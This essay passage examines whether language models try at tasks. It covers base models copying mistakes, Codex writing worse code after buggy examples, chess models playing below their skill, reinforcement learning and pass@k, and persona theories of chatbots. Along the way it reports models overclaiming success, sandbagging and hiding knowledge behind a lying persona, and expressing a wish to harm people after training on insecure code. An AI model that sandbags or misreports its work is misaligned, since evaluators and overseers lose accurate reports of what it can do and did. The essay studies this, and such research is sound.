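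A model can also give a convincing wrong answer because it believes the answer is right, in which case it has tried to do the task and failed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training technique to match a recent human one. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Owen and Bye warn that AI "will claim otherwise". Such claims could mean that some of the models' effort went into looking successful, but models also often seem to misjudge their own work. When Cole and colleagues asked models to predict their scores on hidden engineering tests, the predictions were 21 points too high on average.

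Changing the incentives could help distinguish between these explanations, as with the model whose sums are always one too high. For instance, a researcher could tell the model that someone will check its claims.

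## Whether a base model attempts tasks or only continues documents

A base model can give a wrong answer it could have avoided, because a wrong answer is sometimes the most likely continuation of the text. This differs from sandbagging, where a model answers wrongly for a purpose, such as appearing weaker than it is. The difference suggests to some people that base models only continue documents and never attempt tasks, even when they answer correctly.

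### Getting a base model to add

The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as more text to complete, so getting the answer to a sum means writing the beginning of a document in which that answer would normally come next. A few solved sums followed by an unsolved one are often enough. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) uses the same method, putting three solved examples before each question so that a base model's failure to follow instructions isn't mistaken for a failure at the task.

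The choice of document can also change the answer. Suppose a base model receives this from an arithmetic textbook:

18 + 25 = 43, 46 + 17 = 63, 27 + 38 =

The likeliest continuation is 65. Now suppose the same sum comes at the end of a weak pupil's homework:

18 + 25 = 33, 46 + 17 = 53, 27 + 38 =

This pupil adds each column correctly but never carries, so the most likely continuation is 55. A model that printed the correct sum, 65, would be predicting the text less well.

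The example depends on the pupil's mistakes following a pattern. Suppose another pupil is right 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random from twelve wrong numbers. Each wrong number then has a 5 percent chance, so the right answer is still the most likely one. A model that assigned exactly these probabilities and always printed the most probable answer would get every sum right.

### The argument that base models attempt nothing

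The argument can be put in four steps:

1. To attempt a task, a system has to aim at that task.
2. Training adjusted the base model only to predict text.
3. So the model's only aim, if it has one, is to predict text.
4. So when it prints the right sum, the sum is a by-product of prediction and not the result of an attempt.

*On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) draws the contrast used in the second step, which is that correct answers become a goal of training only in post-training. On this argument, models also begin to attempt tasks only in post-training.

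The third step is the weakest. It treats the training objective as a full description of what the model does, which is half of Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy. The other half, overlooking later training, doesn't apply to a base model because it has had none. Post-training adjusts a model to get high scores from people or programs, so the same reasoning would imply that a post-trained model aims only at high scores and that its right answers are by-products too. Someone might accept that no language model attempts anything, but then the argument no longer distinguishes base models from post-trained ones.

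Another objection is that predicting a competent author may require doing what the author does. Most long sums don't appear in the training data, so a model can reliably predict the total in an accountant's ledger only by calculating it. This is a good reason to think that a base model which predicts such totals is adding, but a weaker reason to think that it is trying to add, since a pocket calculator adds too.

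A third objection is that an output can be directed both at adding and at continuing the document. The marathon runner who ruins a pair of shoes isn't trying to ruin them, and ruining them doesn't help her finish the race. In the textbook, giving the right sum is how the model continues the text correctly, so it is more like a means than a side effect. Someone writing a practice book for trainee teachers might include an answer key and some specimen homework full of realistic mistakes. She is trying to produce a convincing book throughout, but she is trying to get the sums right only when she writes the key. If a base model is like her, it attempts the sum in the textbook but not in the homework.

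### Testing the textbook and the homework

We can apply Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test without deciding whether a base model has aims. The table shows what a base model that predicts both documents well would print for 27 + 38 and how its answer would change with the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Textbook | Homework |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 55 |
| 27 becomes 28 | 66 | 56 |
| "+" becomes "plus" | 65 | 55 |
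| The earlier sums come from the other document | 55 | 65 |

Both answers pass by the criteria in the first three rows, because they change with the query and stay the same when only the wording changes. The answer 55 would therefore count as a failed attempt at adding under this test, although the model was reproducing someone else's mistake.

The last row gives the opposite result. The earlier sums are not part of the query, so replacing them should count as an irrelevant change, but it alters both answers. Both therefore fail the second part of the test, and even the textbook answer no longer counts as an attempt. That seems too strict, because a post-trained model will also change its answer if the user asks it to reply as a weak pupil would. Harding and Sharadin can avoid this result by testing only changes that could come up in use. That would rule out replacing the sums if the model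 will only be used on textbooks.

Comparing explanations works better. "The model is adding" predicts 65 in the first row of both columns, so it is wrong about the homework. "The model is giving the answer this author would give" predicts every answer in the table. But the two explanations are compatible for the textbook, because giving this author's answer requires the correct sum. So it is reasonable to count the textbook answer as an attempt at adding and the homework answer as an attempt at something else, if it is an attempt at all. To sort answers this way, an evaluator has to know what kind of answer fits the document, which is easy here but may not be for a scrap of text from the internet.

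### Codex and buggy code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes an OpenAI experiment much like the homework example. It used Codex, a language model trained further on public code but not to follow instructions. The researchers wrote subtly buggy solutions to 30 of 158 programming problems. Codex then had to solve each of the 158 problems after seeing three others with solutions that were either all correct or all buggy.

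Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after bugs, though the kind of document they were continuing affected their code more.

The researchers say that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to be helpful. They put "trying" in quotation marks because it is unclear to what extent such a model has intentions.

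The bugs might instead have confused Codex and left it unable to write good code. The researchers thought this unlikely because the training data contained plenty of similar mistakes. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) found a much larger effect in other models, whose success rates on one set of problems fell from 41–55 percent to 0.5–3.1 percent. But those models had to notice and work around a bug in the program they were completing. They often seemed to overlook it and wrote the same completions as before. Their failure looks like inability, whereas Codex could have ignored the bugs it was shown, since they were in solutions to other problems.

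The Codex researchers also offered a definition of when a model is capable of something it doesn't do. Either of two conditions is enough:

- A better prompt, training on far less data than pre-training used, a change to the network's internals or some similar technique gets the model to do the task. The technique must draw on abilities latent in the model and not add new ones.
- The model can do a second task, and doing that task requires doing the first.

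The researchers then call a model misaligned if it does one thing when the user would prefer another, even though it is capable of doing the other and of telling which one the user wants. Codex counts as misaligned on this definition because it wrote better code after correct solutions, and they assumed that a little training would teach it to recognise a request for correct code.

The first condition is attractive for base models because it doesn't mention trying. Under it, the model that printed 55 for the homework counts as able to add if the textbook prompt gets 65 from it. But a prompt that dictates the answer would also get 65. Only the requirement that the technique draw on latent abilities excludes that prompt, and the researchers give no test for whether a technique does so.

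The second condition has a similar gap. One example, given under Beth Barnes's post *call for research on evaluating alignment funding advice*, which restates the definition, is that adding three-digit numbers requires being able to add one-digit numbers. A reader objected that outputs alone can't show that one task requires another, because the model may be doing the harder task in some other way. The respondent agreed that the condition needs some assumptions about what happens inside the model.

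### Chess models that match the players

Chess makes it easier to measure whether a model matches the skill shown in a document, because players have numerical ratings. A sequence model can treat a game as a document in which the moves are the words. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), the two players' ratings come before the first move, and changing them changes how strongly the model plays.

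A model can also infer chess players' skill from their moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small models to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human games, which included no ratings or rules. A probe on the larger model's activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

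This model scored about 70 percent against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, but only 17 percent when the game began with 20 random moves. Karvonen attributes the drop to the model continuing these games as if poor players were playing them. The probe classified 99.4 percent of a sample of such games as low-skill. When Karvonen added a pattern associated with high skill to the model's activations, its score in these games rose to 43 percent, while its score in ordinary games rose by less than three points.

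The added pattern recovered about half of the performance the model had lost, so at least that much of the loss was not due to inability. The rest might be, because random moves lead to unfamiliar positions, some of which may already be losing.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what happens inside a model when it plays chess badly. The model, Maia-2, predicts the move a human with a given rating would make, and is not a language model. The study used positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at the highest. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96 percent accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating.

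Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice of move. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. The share still reached 80.0 percent when they retrained the layer only on internal states from the highest rating. The new layer could use only what the low-rating states already contained, so Maia-2's blunders are poor evidence that it can't find the best move. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models work the same way. A comparable test for the homework example would look for 65 in the activations of a model that prints 55.

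Training a model to match players' moves doesn't always limit it to their level. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) mentions evidence that sequence models can reach higher ratings than any player in their training data. This could happen if players tend to agree on good moves but make different mistakes, because a model that always picks the most probable move would then avoid many of those mistakes.

### What is already there before post-training

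Some of the mechanisms for answering questions exist before post-training, whereas we might expect much of this to appear during post-training if that is when attempts begin. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training and found that the attention heads that retrieve answers hardly changed, while those that carry an opinion stated in the prompt became stronger. However, the two versions couldn't receive the same prompts, because "I believe the answer is" relies on "I" meaning the user and "you" meaning the model, a convention the model learns in post-training.

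*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to follow precise instructions. A model trained from the base version of Qwen2.5 scored 87.8 on a standard test, while one trained from the version that already followed instructions scored 89.1. A base model can therefore learn to follow instructions without first learning from examples of good responses. We don't know how well the base model followed instructions before this training, because the researchers could not run the test on base models, which have no chat format.

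The evidence on reasoning is more mixed. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tried to reproduce the performance of reasoning models in their base models by switching on particular reasoning behaviours, with guidance from the reasoning models. How much performance this recovered depended heavily on whether the reasoning model had learned by reinforcement or by imitating another model's reasoning, which suggests that the two kinds of training teach different things.

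### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The Codex definition assumes we can distinguish training that draws out an ability from training that adds one. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning draws out abilities or adds them when it rewards a model for answers that a program can check.

Most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k samples. For a single problem, if each sample has the same independent probability p of being right,

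pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that the model solves 1 percent of the time has a pass@1 of 1 percent and a pass@256 of about 92 percent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than their starting models with one sample per problem but worse with many. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 samples. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning for the 25 hardest problems it had solved on an easier test and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They conclude that the training makes existing solutions more reliable and doesn't add new ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-14B. After training, the share of problems it solved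 with one sample rose by 2.1 points, while the share it solved at least once in 64 samples fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that reinforcement learning does add abilities. A model that gets each step right 30 percent of the time solves a five-step problem about 0.24 percent of the time (0.3⁵). At 70 percent per step, it solves the problem about 17 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had never solved in 128 samples before this training, it could solve 22.6 percent at least one time in eight afterward.

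Part of this disagreement is about how many samples to allow. A model with a 0.24 percent chance of solving a problem will fail on all of 128 samples about 73 percent of the time, but will succeed at least once in 1,024 samples about 92 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues would say that training gave the model the ability to solve the problem, while Yue and colleagues would say that it already had that ability. Wang and colleagues' description is more natural for a user who wants the answer once. Someone who is worried about a dangerous skill and expects an attacker to sample thousands of times has reason to prefer Yue and colleagues' description.

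The length of training matters too. In Tang, Cao and colleagues' *Ring-Zero* (2026), reinforcement learning on a base model with a trillion weights at first raised pass@1024, which then levelled off while pass@1 kept rising. Tang and colleagues call these phases discovery and sharpening. A plateau in one training run is weak evidence for their general claim that reinforcement learning can't go beyond what pre-training supplied. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests one reason for such plateaus. When every sample fails, none earns a better reward than the others, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Giving the model a little help from a teacher on problems just out of reach raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

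None of these pass@k figures separates how often a model attempts a problem from how often its attempts succeed. A base model that attempts a problem in 10 percent of samples and solves it in half of those has the same pass@k, for every k, as one that always attempts it and succeeds 5 percent of the time. So training could raise pass@k just by making a model attempt problems more often. This is plausible in Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests, because the prompts included no solved examples and the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text.

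Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, come closer to separating the two. They scored a small model's mathematics strictly, requiring a right answer in a set format, and leniently, ignoring the format. Early training mostly improved the strict score. They reproduced this without training by steering the original model with the internal features that training had strengthened, most of which concerned layout. Steering raised the strict score from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the trained model, and changed the lenient score much less. Another 2,000 steps of training, however, raised the lenient score from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. These results show how easily a gain in presentation can look like a gain in ability, although format isn't the same as attempting, since a right answer in the wrong format is still a successful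 attempt.

### What post-training changes

If a model attempts tasks only after post-training, a base model's right answers are not evidence of ability, however many it gives. The best support for that view is Bigoulaeva and colleagues' finding that the internal state formed by a written instruction starts to determine how the network handles a query only after instruction training. But the finding concerns instructions, and a base model can also take its task from solved examples. It is hard to see why 65 should be an attempt after "What is 27 + 38?" and a by-product after a page of correct sums.

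Post-training may instead make a helpful reply the usual continuation of a bare question, which could otherwise begin a worksheet, an exam or a forum thread. On the view that base models simulate authors, the assistant is one more character. On this account, post-training raises the probability of an attempt but leaves the success rate per attempt about the same, as Harding and Sharadin expect. This fits the unchanged answer-retrieval heads and Du and colleagues' early results. A base model's failure on a bare question would then be very weak evidence that it can't answer the question.

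But longer training also seems to change the abilities themselves. Du and colleagues' later gains were in correct answers, not just in format, and Wang and colleagues' models became more accurate at most individual steps. Those models had already had some post-training, so the results don't show how much the first stages of post-training add to a base model. Where training improves the success rate per attempt, the base and post-trained versions need separate claims about what they can do.

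One could separate changes in what the model attempts from changes in how well it succeeds by giving the base and post-trained versions solved examples and comparing their success rates over attempts alone. Equal rates would mean that post-training had changed only what the model attempts. Someone who thinks base models attempt nothing would object that the base model had no attempts to count.

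## Who is trying: the network, the conversation or the character

If a chatbot's assistant is a character that a network portrays, "the model tried to add" could refer to the network, the character, one conversation or the whole product. The difference matters because, on the conditional analysis, the thing that is able to add must be the same thing that would add if it tried.

### Five possible subjects

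| Possible subject | What it is | When it begins | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | the numbers that training produced | when training stops | when someone deletes the last copy |
| A running instance | one copy of the weights at work on particular hardware | when a computer loads the weights | when the computer stops running them |
| The thread of a conversation | a series of computing steps, each of which receives the text so far | with the first message | when nobody continues the conversation |
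| The character | the speaker or agent that the text portrays | when the text starts to portray it | when the text drops it or another character replaces it |
| The whole system | the weights plus the sampling method, developer's instructions, filters and tools | when a developer puts the parts together | when the developer withdraws or rebuilds it |

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for 23 + 34 on Monday, then asks for 24 + 34 in the same chat on Friday. The conversation is the same, and the character probably is too. But the second answer may well come from a different machine, and the developer could have replaced the weights in between.

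Claims about what a language model can do are usually about its weights, which are a list of numbers that do nothing until a computer runs them. People similarly say that a spreadsheet program can sort a column, although only a running copy does the sorting. This causes little confusion because every copy would do the same.

A running instance generates text one token at a time. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that its operator could pause it halfway through a sentence, use the computer for something else and resume a week later without changing the output. An attempt at a long proof may therefore be split among several machines.

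The whole system can do tasks that the network can't do alone. If a chatbot sends 2,347 × 5,678 to a calculator and prints the result, the system has multiplied the numbers, though the network may only have determined when to use the calculator.

### The network as a simulator

On the simulator view, a network that has learned to predict text is a device for running characters, and it does not share their goals. The idea spread from a 2022 online essay. Its defenders compare the network to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam. If the student gets a chemistry question wrong, the mistake reflects the student's ability and not a fault in the laws of physics. By the same reasoning, a wrong sum shows what one character can do, and another character run by the same network might get it right. But the comparison is limited, because a network can portray an expert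 only as well as it can produce the expert's answers.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) develop this view for chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They suggest describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can say what the character wants without implying that the network wants anything. But unlike an actor, who usually studies one part in advance, a network maintains a range of characters that fit the text so far and narrows that range as the text continues.

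They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions and finally reveals, say, a teapot. If the user has it generate that last reply again, it may name a bucket instead, which fits all its earlier answers equally well. It had never settled on an object. (A model that wrote one down in hidden notes would have.)

Who is adding can be just as unsettled. Suppose a base model is continuing a pupil's homework in which no sum so far has needed a carry. The text fits both a pupil who can add and a pupil who never carries. Both would answer 23 + 34 with 57, so nothing determines which of them the model portrayed. If trying belongs to characters, no definite character is making this attempt. That matters little here, because both pupils are trying to add. It would matter more if the text also fitted a pupil who was copying a friend's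 answers instead of adding.

Shanahan and colleagues attribute abilities to the simulator and agency to its characters. By the simulator they mean the base model together with its sampling method and user interface. They say it has at least the combined capacities of all its characters but no agency of its own, "not even in a degraded sense". They were writing about base models, and they allowed that further training might blur the line between simulator and character.

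Tools also blur the line between playing a role and acting. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) observes that when a chatbot in the role of an assistant sends an email, a real email goes out. Shanahan still denies that such an agent has desires of its own, even a desire to help. A lack of desires alone wouldn't stop it from trying, as the chess player with no wish to win shows. If chatbots can't try, there must be a stronger reason, such as that they have no intentions at all.

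### The assistant as one character among many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies a similar picture to post-trained models. Marks and colleagues propose that a network learns in pre-training to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. They think it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as we do with a character in a novel, even if it is doubtful whether the network itself has beliefs or goals.

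Some of their evidence comes from what models learn in training. Models that learn to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming questions also start expressing a desire to harm people. These behaviors have little in common as tasks, but someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious. Models don't start expressing this desire if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because they are then only doing as asked. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

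Some model outputs also make more sense coming from a character than from a machine. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why a developer would reward this, but a human shopkeeper might say it.

The third kind of evidence comes from inside networks. When GPT-4o learned to misbehave in the way described above, one of the internal features that became more active also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several chat models have a direction in their activations that represents how much the speaker resembles an assistant, and their base versions already have it. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from pre-training may be the easiest for researchers to interpret, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

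None of this shows that only the character has goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of positions on whether the network has any:

- The network is like a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals, which wears the Assistant as a mask.
- The network contains a simple "router" that switches between characters. The switching could serve a goal that no character has, such as keeping users engaged.
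- The network is like an operating system. It runs the simulation, and every goal belongs to a character inside it.

They add that another character might be playing the Assistant, as an actor would, or that the network might be simulating a story whose plot leads to outcomes the Assistant never intended. They are unsure which position is right.

In one of their experiments, a user's message offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task that depends on a coin flip. Heads means calculating a dice probability, and tails means planning how to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, and the network has to continue the user's words. It writes "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of this test, the base model for Sonnet typically gave the two results about equal odds.

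The Assistant isn't speaking here, so its preferences seem to affect text outside its own lines. This could be because the network has come to share those preferences, as on the shoggoth view, or because the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes, as on the operating system view. Marks and colleagues also report a result that counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as part of a computer notebook file, much as a base model might. They see no sign of consistent goals in such text. This is fairly weak evidence that the network has none, because a notebook file offers few chances to pursue a goal.

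### The conversation as an agent

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" tied to conversation threads. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that, for Chalmers, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, and quasi-desires work the same way. The prefix "quasi" leaves open whether these are real beliefs and desires.

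Chalmers identifies the speaker with the thread by ruling out the alternatives. Weights can't respond to anyone until hardware runs them, conversations move between machines, and a developer can switch networks partway through without seeming to replace the speaker. The thread persists through both changes. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which is real and lasting even though it runs on many computers.

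Congdon objects that quasi-beliefs are too easy to have, since Chalmers grants that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has them. This is a serious objection to an account of minds, but it matters less for a substitute for trying. A Roomba stuck under the sofa was trying, in some thin sense, to clean the room, while a Roomba on its charger was not, and only the first case is evidence of how well a Roomba cleans.

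A more damaging objection is that one prompt can reverse a chatbot's quasi-beliefs. If the user tells the chatbot to play a villain, the thread continues but its apparent aims change, so the thread has no single set of aims. Congdon also expects that a developer could alternate between two networks at every token and still get coherent text. An evaluator who credited that thread with an ability would be describing a mixture of the two networks.

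A commenter on the newsletter pauldfr favors treating conversations, rather than characters, as the agents. The commenter suspects that people talk of personas because they are looking for one set of beliefs and desires to give to the whole network, when each conversation roughly marks out a separate agent with its own. Goldstein and Levinstein considered the idea of one agent per conversation as a reply to the worry about wording.

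The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anyone is present throughout a conversation, since each step may run in a different data centre and only the transcript connects them. He compares this to seeing a new doctor at every appointment, where even perfect notes would not make the second doctor the same person as the first. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies that a fair comparison would need doctors with identical brains and past experiences, because copies of a network are the same in both respects. The dispute hardly matters when a model does a sum in a step or two. It matters more when an agent gives up after four hours of work, because the evaluator then wants to know whether the same thing was trying throughout.

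### Characters with minds of their own

Chalmers leaves open whether the quasi-agents have real beliefs. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that characters plausibly have real beliefs, desires and intentions. They rely on Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns". On this view, something has mental states if ascribing them is the most efficient way to predict its behaviour accurately. Thinking about what the assistant wants is a far easier way to predict what a chatbot will say next than calculating with billions of weights.

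The same seems true of the parts people play in games, so Keeling and Street have to explain the difference. Suppose Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons, she as a ruthless queen and he as a bard. Callum can predict the game by thinking about what the queen wants, but he can do so just as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants to keep the game going and has ideas about how the queen would behave. Thinking about Roberta still works when she stops to argue about the rules. The two players' minds are enough to explain everything, so there is no need to suppose that the queen has a mind of her own.

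A chatbot's assistant would be like the queen if the network were like Roberta. Keeling and Street reject this comparison because many copies of a network, or several different networks, may contribute to one character, and because the network shows no unified psychology outside its chats. In the film *Cast Away*, Chuck supplies the mind of a volleyball called Wilson, but Keeling and Street deny that users do the same for a chatbot's character. People can check their guesses about what the character thinks against the chatbot's replies, while they would have nothing to check guesses about Wilson against.

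Their argument is weakest where it rules out a mind in the network. They cite Marks and colleagues' evidence about text outside chats, but the coin experiment in the same work is evidence against their view. They also hold that a character can survive a move from one copy of the network to another because the copies work identically. It isn't obvious why a network's own mind, if it had one, could not survive in the same way.

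Keeling and Street don't try to prove Dennett's view, and Chalmers says most philosophers don't think being interpretable in this way is enough for belief. Birch thinks users project the character onto the conversation, and Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talk of chatbots' thoughts as make-believe.

If Keeling and Street are right, a character in the weights is only a potential mind until a conversation brings it out. It can change gradually and remain the same character, but a prompt that transforms it suddenly may replace it with another. The instruction "You are a pirate" may produce something too thin to have a mind. "The Assistant" can therefore mean either a general set of traits that post-training produced or any of the millions of separate characters that show those traits in particular conversations.

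### One ability, two subjects

Many of these views cause trouble for ability claims, because they give the ability to the network and the trying to a character:

1. When an evaluator says that a model can add, the ability belongs to the network.
2. When a chatbot tries to add, the trying belongs to the character.
3. The character is not the network.
4. On the conditional analysis, something is able to add if and only if that same thing would add if it tried.
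5. So, on that analysis, a character's attempts can't show that the network is able to add.

The first premise fits how people talk about risk, since they want to know what a set of weights could do, whoever uses it. The second is the sixth candidate's proposal. The third is hard to deny, because one network can portray two characters at once. Marks and colleagues come close to asserting the first two together. They expect the Assistant to have humanlike intentions, but say that the network's capabilities limit how well the Assistant can carry them out. They compare a chatbot that says 9.11 is greater than 9.9 to a character in a novel who gives the wrong boiling point for water because the author doesn't know the right one.

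Treating a program and its running copies as interchangeable is harmless because the copies all have the same abilities, but characters run by one network have different abilities. Suppose a network that can play chess well is writing a story about Nora, a novice in her first tournament. Nora is trying hard to win, but she moves her queen to a square where a pawn can take it. Her attempt fails, but this is no reason to think that the network plays badly.

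Suppose a single reply contains a debate about a bridge. Its two halves would cost 27 and 38 million dollars. Ana wants the town to build it and correctly gives the total as 65 million. Ben, whom the text portrays as careless with numbers, opposes it and gives the total as 55 million. Each is trying to win the debate. If both aims belonged to the network, it would be trying to make each of them beat the other. It would also have passed and failed the same addition test in one reply.

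### Giving the ability to the character

One solution is to drop the first premise and say that characters have the abilities. It is natural to say that Nora can't play chess well, that Ana can add, and that Ben can't add reliably. A shop that rents a chatbot also has good reason to care about what its assistant can do, rather than what the same network could do as another character.

This could be a serious mistake for dangerous skills, as an example from Marks and colleagues suggests. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to portray Alice, who knows what happened and lies about it. Or it might usually portray an honest Alice but switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who is honest when he says he doesn't know. In the second case, an evaluator looking for a character that was lying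 or sandbagging would find none, even though the network has the information and another prompt might bring Alice back.

It is also unclear what determines a character's abilities. A story can describe Vera as the world chess champion, but if the network can't find a champion's moves, Vera will blunder. Perhaps Vera is still a brilliant player because the story describes her as one, but then we can't use her ability to predict the moves we would get. If instead she can play only as well as the network can make her play, we need to know how well the network plays.

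A better version is that the network can do a task if it can portray a character who would succeed at the task by trying. Nora's blunder then doesn't count against the network's ability, because the same network can portray a strong player. This fits Shanahan and colleagues' remark that the simulator has the capacities of all its characters. But it gives up the fourth premise, because it assigns the trying to the character and the ability to the network. It also has to exclude characters who succeed only because the prompt has given them the winning moves, the problem Harding and Sharadin found with prompts that dictate the answer.

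### Giving the attempt to the network

Another way out is to drop the second premise and say that the network does the trying. Cappelen and Dever would accept this, because they argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that ChatGPT itself is a complete cognitive agent. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) more cautiously holds that the everyday habit of ascribing beliefs and desires to language models gives some reason to accept that they have them, unless other evidence defeats that reason.

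Attributing the trying to the network explains the chess story well. The network was trying to portray a novice, not to win, so losing the queen was not a failed attempt at good chess. In the debate, it was trying to write both sides of an argument, which is not contradictory.

The ordinary assistant is a harder case. If a network is always trying to portray someone, then when the assistant answers "57", the network is trying to portray a helpful assistant, and we still have to show that it is also trying to add. Marks and colleagues say that the network is "trying" to simulate the Assistant, and they put the word in quotation marks. Still, adding is how the network portrays an assistant who gets sums right, just as it was how the network continued the arithmetic textbook.

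People who think networks have no goals could accept a weaker version of this, based on Harding and Sharadin's definition, which doesn't require an agent. Ana's total counts as directed at adding because correct addition best explains it. Ben's total does not, because the network was producing the mistake a careless speaker would make.

### The network as an actor

The remaining option is to say that both the character and the network are trying, because a network acts through its characters as an actor does. An actor who plays a murderer doesn't kill anyone, but if the character has to add up a restaurant bill aloud and there is no script, the actor really adds it up. Tasks such as translating and choosing chess moves are like adding up the bill, because producing the right text is all there is to doing them.

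Even so, an actor can do what a character does without sharing the character's aim. If a chess master plays Nora on stage, the master makes real moves, but only Nora is trying to win with them. A character's attempt also counts as the actor's only if playing the part well requires the actor to do the task as well as possible. This is the case when the character is at least as skilled as the actor, so it may hold for Ana and for an expert assistant, but not for Nora or Ben.

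This also removes the conflict in the debate. Only Ana and Ben are trying to win. But if the text portrays both as eloquent, the network may be trying to write a persuasive speech for each, and both speeches are fair evidence of how persuasively it can write.

To apply this, an evaluator has to judge how skilled the character is compared with the network, but the network's skill is what the test is supposed to reveal. The evaluator could avoid this problem by asking for the most skilled character possible, provided that the network doesn't just imitate how experts talk.

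A deeper objection is that there may be no actor. Shanahan and colleagues say that a chatbot is role play "all the way down", with no performer who has aims of its own. In the version that Marks and colleagues describe, the actor behind the Assistant is another character. The same mismatch would then arise, because the actor would be trying while the network still had the ability.

The comparison holds despite this objection only if acting through a character requires nothing more of the network than producing output aimed at the task. In that case, the character is a background condition, like the wording of the prompt or the temperature. Portraying Nora and portraying a champion are then two conditions for the same network, and only portraying the champion fairly tests how well it can play.

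## Whether playing a character can stand in for trying

According to the sixth candidate, a model tries to do a task when it adopts a character who would try to do it. On this view, a network is trying to add 23 and 34 if it portrays a careful, helpful assistant, who would try to add them, but not if it portrays the shop's assistant, who would decline to do the sum.

Adopting a character differs from accepting an instruction, because a character can accept a job and then do it carelessly. It also differs from representing a goal, such as adding, because a goal of that kind concerns one task, while a character has a general way of approaching tasks. An evaluator who knew that a model was playing someone diligent could apply that knowledge to thousands of tasks, though the prompt would still have to supply each one.

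If this is right, giving a model a different character should sometimes change how well it performs.

### Children and experts

In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) gave the open model Vicuna-13B a prompt such as "If you were a 4-year-old", then had it choose between two slot machines for ten turns. Characters aged 13 and 20 won more than those aged 2 and 4, and winnings stopped rising with age after 20. The older characters also explored less and chose the machine that seemed better more often. But the result concerns the character's skill more than its effort, since a small child who plays badly may be trying as hard as an adult.

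In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. It did better when playing an expert in the subject than when playing an expert in an unrelated field. That gap alone doesn't show whether the right expert raised the score or the wrong one lowered it.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested six open models with and without an expert character. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6 percent with no character to 68.0 percent with a brief description of an expert and 66.3 percent with a long one. In one case, Mistral-7B correctly calculated the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when playing a mathematics expert.

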